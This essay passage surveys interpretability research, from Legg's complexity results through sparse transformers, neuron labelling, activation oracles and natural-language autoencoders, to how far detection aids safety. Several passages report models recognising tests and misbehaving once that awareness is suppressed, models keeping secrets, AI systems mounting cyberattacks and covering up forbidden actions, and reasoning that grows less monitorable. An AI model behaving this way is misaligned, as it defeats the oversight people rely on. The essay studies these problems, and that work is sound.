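The proof constructs a sequence that *p* always predicts wrongly. Each symbol in the sequence is the opposite of *p*'s prediction. For example, if *p* predicts 0 at the start and afterwards repeats the last symbol, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A program that generates the sequence needs only a copy of *p* and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is barely more complex than *p*. But if *p* can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, this sequence must be more complex than *n*. So *p*'s complexity can't be much less than *n*.

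The theorem rules out a short program that learns everything, even with unlimited data and computing time. It doesn't show that a useful AI needs that much complexity, because it covers all sequences up to the complexity limit, including ones constructed to make the predictor fail. Legg also showed that at every level of complexity, a simple predictor can learn some sequences. For example, if a sequence begins with a million random digits and then continues with zeros forever, a predictor that always guesses 0 will be right about every digit after the first million.

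A complex system can still be explainable, as Legg's own predictor shows. It runs every program of up to *n* bits in parallel, waits until *h* of them have produced enough output, and copies one that agrees with the data so far. Here *h* is the number of those programs that go on producing output forever. For *n* = 1,000, storing *h* takes about 1,021 bits, while the rest of the predictor has a fixed length, so almost all the complexity is in *h*. A designer can explain what *h* means and how the predictor uses it, even though she has no general way to calculate it. The Collatz loop, by contrast, is only a few lines long but very hard to reason about.

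Legg also argued that beyond a moderate level of complexity, the analysis of prediction algorithms runs into Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which some true statements cannot be proved in a given formal system. This conclusion is more awkward for MIRI because it limits what anyone could hope to prove about a powerful AI. It doesn't refute the effability principle, which requires only more insight, but a complete mathematical theory looks less realistic.

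### Training a network to be readable

Researchers can also keep gradient descent and restrict what it produces. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, while forcing most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). A zero weight means no connection, so a researcher has fewer routes to trace from input to output.

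For each of several simple tasks, Gao and colleagues cut the network down to the smallest part that could still do the task, which they call a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary, dense models that were similarly good at predicting text. The researchers also disabled the circuit while leaving the rest of the network alone, and performance fell sharply. This test matters because a part that can do a task by itself might not be the part the whole network uses.

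Making a network sparse so that it is easier to read usually makes it somewhat less capable. A dense network could copy a sparse one of the same shape by setting the same weights to zero, so the best dense network of a given size is at least as good as the best sparse one. The 16-fold figure doesn't reflect this loss because it compares models of similar performance, not similar size.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tested whether single weights have explanations of their own. It compared sparse models, including one trained on computer code, with dense ones such as Pythia-70m. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had such explanations, far more than in the dense models. The paper also counts the zeros as trivially explained, which is generous, because a zero shows only that two units don't affect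 each other directly, not what either unit does. The scale is also small. GPT-3 has about 2,500 times as many parameters as Pythia-70m, and circuits for simple tasks are far from the larger divisions Yudkowsky had in mind, such as the one between beliefs and preferences.

Gao and colleagues also took an existing dense model and trained a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. They trained the pair so that a computation could begin in one model, cross into the other and still predict text well. If the translation is faithful, developers could keep using a dense model and study its sparse counterpart to understand how the dense one works.

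## Can a trained network be explained in words afterwards?

A designer who gives an AI a separate preference function knows where its preferences are, but a researcher studying a trained network has to find out whether it keeps its preferences in any one place. Her explanation of the network is a hypothesis, which she can test by disabling parts of it, as Gao and colleagues did with their sparse circuits. Weight-sparse training makes the search easier, but researchers still have to discover what the network learned. They have mainly tried to name its parts or to train another model to describe its activations in sentences.

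### Naming the parts

A neuron in a trained network is a unit that combines many numbers into one, called its activation. The natural way to name a neuron is to collect the texts or images that activate it most strongly and look for a theme. Sometimes there is no obvious theme, as with a well-known neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons because it needs more concepts than it has neurons. For example, two neurons could represent three topics as pairs of activations: French as (1, 0), football as (−0.5, 0.87) and poison as (−0.5, −0.87). To detect a topic, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that topic's pair and adds the results. The total is about 1 for a text on that topic and about −0.5 for a text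 on either of the others. The network can therefore tell the three topics apart, though neither neuron stands for a single topic. If a text is about French football, the pairs add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the totals for both topics drop to about 0.5, so the scheme works best when topics rarely occur together. Anthropic's researchers had shown that superposition can arise in training when each useful concept is rare in the data.

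If networks work this way, reading neurons one at a time is of little use. Researchers therefore trained second models, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate what the neurons mix together. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary that usually has many more entries than the network has neurons. It rewrites each set of activations as a weighted sum of a few entries, and it is trained to stay close to the original while using as few entries as possible. In the example above, it would ideally learn one entry for each topic, and a researcher could name the entries instead of the neurons.

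In practice the rewriting leaves an error, and it's unclear how much that error matters. Neel Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders were good for coming up with explanations that nobody had thought of. But when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect, simpler tools such as linear probes worked better. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, with the weights fitted to labelled examples.

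### Are the neurons already readable?

In late 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its own evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped find some of that evidence. In 2019, he and his colleague Chris Olah found a circuit in an image network where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. He now says no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons.

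The network, InceptionV1, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata trained versions with newer architectural features, keeping the size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret. When he made the network smaller, its neurons covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, instead of mixing unrelated ones. He also watched neurons change during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might have thought these were unrelated.

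Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Some of the increase comes from better tools and newer models, but Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage also depends on how many weak activations the researcher counts and what the researcher calls one job. He presents his essay as a working hypothesis.

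His colleagues tested the idea more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), using another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On each pass through the network, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, and the model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. So for any given piece of text, a researcher might be able to ignore most of the neurons. But an average can hide rare failures, and safety researchers often worry about rare behaviour.

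Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on individual neurons and write a short description of each. A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is an easy comparison. For example, one neuron in the study responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. The description "Colorado" would separate a Denver travel guide from most random passages, but it would miss the tornadoes and might not separate passages about Colorado from passages about Utah.

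A more demanding test looked only at the range where a neuron fires strongly, and used the descriptions to simulate how strongly it fires on each word. Replacing a disabled neuron's output with the simulated values repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could repair at best. This is better evidence because the description had to supply values that the network could use.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, looked instead at what neurons do to the rest of the network. The network multiplies a fixed list of numbers by a neuron's activation and adds the result to the running state that later layers read. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps the model name both John the Ripper, a password-cracking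 tool, and the author of the fourth Gospel. The two prompts have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. An automated description based on when the neuron fires didn't mention John.

Facts were more spread out, and Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got one wrong, although most of the neurons involved represented related concepts. They used the Jacobian lens to read what neurons add. It estimates the concepts present in a model's intermediate layers by averaging how small changes there affect later results. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some text positions contribute so much noise that they corrupt the lens's average, and built a version that mostly discards those positions.

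In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used readable neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat searches for keywords or similar passages, but classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better. Unlike the classifiers, the neurons need no labels or extra training, so a developer could use them to look for a problem she has no examples of.

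*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026), objects that Goodfire's results depend on which texts the researchers tested. An explanation is worth having if it predicts what a model will do in an unfamiliar situation better than reading the prompt does. The writer wanted to see results on gibberish, attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Another hard case is text that developers emphasise in training, such as a document describing how the model should behave. Accuracy of 95% on familiar text is weak evidence of how well the descriptions would work in these cases, though the objection doesn't refute the findings.

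### Translating activations into text

Instead of naming thousands of neurons, a researcher could ask a question about all of them at once. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer such questions. The researcher runs the model she wants to study on a prompt and copies some of its activations, usually from halfway through the network. She then writes a question for the oracle, which starts as a copy of the same model, and leaves a placeholder for each activation. Early in the oracle's processing, the software adds the copied activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at that placeholder:

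h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The double bars mean length. If *v* has length 50 and *h* has length 10, the software shrinks *v* to length 10 before adding it, so the copied activation is neither too weak nor too strong relative to *h*.

The oracle learned from about a million examples. In some, it answered questions about the instructions a model had received, or yes/no questions such as whether a film review was positive. In others, it predicted up to 20 words or word fragments just before or after the copied activations. The prediction task needs no human labels, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like.

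Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models gave hints about a word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle's training had included no activations from models with this kind of extra training, and the word didn't appear in the prompts. The oracle named the right word 21% of the time, a large improvement on the 4% achieved by the best earlier method that looked inside the model, but it was still wrong about four times in five.

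The oracle can also be right for the wrong reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that it may reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that. If the text is an angry letter, the oracle might correctly guess "the writer is angry" from the letter without revealing anything about what the model was going to do. The secret-word test avoids the simplest version of this problem because the word wasn't in the text. Answers can also be too generic to verify, as about half of the free-text answers were in tests on safety tasks described in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026). It helps somewhat to ask the same question several times and keep only the answers that mostly agree.

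*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train a model to describe activations without knowing the correct descriptions in advance. One model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description. Another, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. The two are trained together. The verbalizer gets a larger reward when the squared error of the reconstruction is smaller, and the reconstructor learns directly from the original activation.

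The score is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If these errors are 0.15 and 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8. According to Anthropic's plain-language account, the descriptions start out unhelpful and become more informative as the reconstruction improves.

This avoids the problem with the warehouse planner's explaining module, which learned from operators' ratings. A soothing falsehood raises the verbalizer's score only if it helps the reconstructor. But the score doesn't reward truth either, and the two models could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both on ordinary summaries of text, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far.

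The researchers tested one description by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 had read the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". The description of its activations at the line break suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then ended the next line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of the lines were odd. Still, this is evidence that the description had captured something the model used.

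Other descriptions contained falsehoods. Given a text about a dynasty, the verbalizer might name a king the text never mentions. The theme is usually right even when the detail is wrong, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions for neighbouring words. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises the method because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, so the verbalizer may invent the thoughts that a monitor is looking for.

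Invented descriptions are particularly hard to rule out when they concern what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Claude suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They couldn't observe its beliefs, so they checked how often the descriptions mentioned testing. The descriptions mentioned it more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. However, a verbalizer that only recognised test-like text would produce the same pattern. Stronger evidence that the autoencoder is useful comes from an experiment in which AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the autoencoder found the cause of the misalignment more effectively than agents with other tools, and could do so without seeing the model's training data.

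### Two laboratories change course

Nanda's team announced in December 2025 that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls progress towards that goal disappointing. Sparse autoencoders had large errors that showed no sign of disappearing. When researchers disabled part of a network, other parts could compensate, which made the results hard to interpret. Models had also begun to work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so an explanation of one pass through the network covered less of what they did.

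The team preferred problems where it could measure success. Its main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misalignment in the company's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Researchers compared its activations on a prompt about being tested with those on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference while the model ran, it misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The method required only one pair of prompts and very little understanding of how the model worked.

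One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thought the field was giving up on understanding intelligence, and doubted that scientists could have planned the most important discoveries around their expected use. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements and that these could greatly reduce the risk. This disagreement matters for effability because subtracting a vector can make a test more accurate, but it doesn't give designers a new idea comparable to the separation of beliefs from preferences.

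Anthropic's interpretability team followed on 3 December 2026, when Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it would concentrate on safety work likely to bring benefits within 18 months. Lindsey said that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was working better. Anthropic also needed to explain specific incidents, because AI systems had aimed cyberattacks at real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

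Another reason was that developers could rely less on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A dangerous plan would now be easier to miss, though this doesn't show that either model conceals one.

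Anthropic already runs monitors based on these translation tools while people use its models, but Lindsey's team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Neither laboratory has shown that complete explanation is impossible, and Google DeepMind says it might work with more time and investment. Anthropic published Shone and Dunlap's two posts on readable neurons ten days before its announcement.

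### From labels to decisions

Even a complete set of accurate labels wouldn't satisfy the effability principle. Suppose a customer-service model refuses a refund while neurons labelled "angry customer", "late request" and "company policy" are all active. The model may have refused because of the policy or because the customer was angry. The labels are the same in both cases, so to tell which it was, a designer has to know how the parts affect one another.

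Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that the connections between concepts can be hard to interpret even when every concept is labelled perfectly. The concepts interact through a state with far fewer dimensions than there are concepts, which can create strong connections between concepts that never occur together. A researcher might find a large weight from "angry customer" to "refuse" that does nothing in practice, or even makes the model slightly worse. They tried to identify such weights in a single-layer network, which is much simpler than a model like Claude.

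Researchers can still trace some decisions. Tigges and colleagues examined which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and the rabbit experiment linked a plan to the line of verse that followed. Both explain how parts relate, so they count towards effability. But each covers only one neuron or one line, and neither shows where a model's preferences are or whether they are separate from its beliefs.

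A familiar word can make an explanation look more complete than it is. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned AI researchers against giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND", because the programmer still has to prove that the part understands anything. He suggested calling it something like "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still tell that it understood. The same test is useful for a neuron labelled "deception", which might fire when the model intends to deceive somebody but also when it reads a detective novel. Conceptual legibility has a similar weakness if operators recognise the words but the machine uses them differently.

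### What a warning is good for

Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that reading a dangerous system's thoughts wouldn't be enough to produce a safe one. If developers discovered that a moderately capable AI was planning to kill people, they still wouldn't know how to build a more capable AI that had no such plans. If one company refused to run its system, a competitor could build another a couple of years later.

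The usual reply is that developers can find out what went wrong and retrain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a small example from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training data in which somebody had translated the prompts, but not the answers, into English. Developers can correct data like that, but a dangerous goal might be harder to trace, particularly if it came from the ordinary process of rewarding results.

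How much detection helps also depends on how often training produces a safe model. Suppose 20% of training runs do, and a detector catches 90% of the unsafe models without ever rejecting a safe one. Out of 100 runs, 20 safe models and 8 unsafe ones pass, so a model that passes has a 71% chance of being safe. If only 2% of runs produce a safe model, the chance falls to about 17%. Yudkowsky expects safe results to be rare, so he expects little from repeated attempts, but someone who thinks they are fairly common has good reason to value even an imperfect detector. The calculation assumes the detector stays equally accurate, which may not be true if developers train against it.

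Looking inside a network can at least show whether a repair has worked. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped it would let developers identify a model's dangerous knowledge. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous information about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which someone who checked only the models' answers could have missed.
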